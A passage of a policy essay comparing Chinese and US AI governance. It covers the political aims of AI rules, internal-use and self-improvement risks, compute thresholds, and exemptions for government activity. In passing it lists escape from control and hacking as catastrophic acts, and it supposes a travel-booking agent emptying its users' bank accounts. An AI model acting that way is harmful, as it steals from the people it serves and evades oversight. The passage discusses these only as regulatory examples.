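The clearest Chinese additions are political. Only China's government makes protecting an official ideology an aim of AI governance, and no American text above treats a true but unwelcome statement about the government as an AI risk. Both governments, however, influence which harms their experts may call risks. In July 2025 the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework.

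The state laws add one important category, the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The risk of letting an unreleased model run a laboratory's research does not fit neatly into any of TC260's three classes. The preface to Framework 3.0 does warn about AI that improves itself, which the state laws do not mention by name. OpenAI and Google DeepMind include self-improving AI in their policies.

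The American definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a military system that killed 50 people by mistake might not count. Under the 2021 Norms, by contrast, Chinese officials should not abuse their power over AI. This is one of the few points on which a Chinese text is, on paper, stricter about its own government's conduct than its American counterpart.

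### A model's power and its conduct

Who has to comply depends largely on how powerful a model is in the United States, and on how it behaves and what people use it for in China. The US state laws start with a threshold of computing power, company policies with dangerous abilities, and the federal review with the most advanced models. In China, a company usually comes under the binding rules because it offers a service to the public or does research that raises ethical concerns.

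This is much less true of the rules' subject matter. The American definition of catastrophic risk lists acts, including cyberattacks and escape from control, and the White House accord calls for companies to stop their models from hacking. TC260 includes the degree of intelligence in its grading. Its 2024 call to register powerful systems and its 2026 preface on self-improving AI also concern how powerful a model is.

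The summary also fits the state laws better than the country as a whole, because NIST's guidance, though voluntary, applies to a small company's hiring software as much as to a frontier model. If a travel-booking agent built on a modest model emptied its users' bank accounts, the three state laws would not apply, since the model is below 10²⁶ calculations, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary consumer and criminal law. China's planned mandatory standard for public agents would cover the agent. If a far more powerful model did the same damage from inside a laboratory, the state laws could apply, but the Chinese standard would not.
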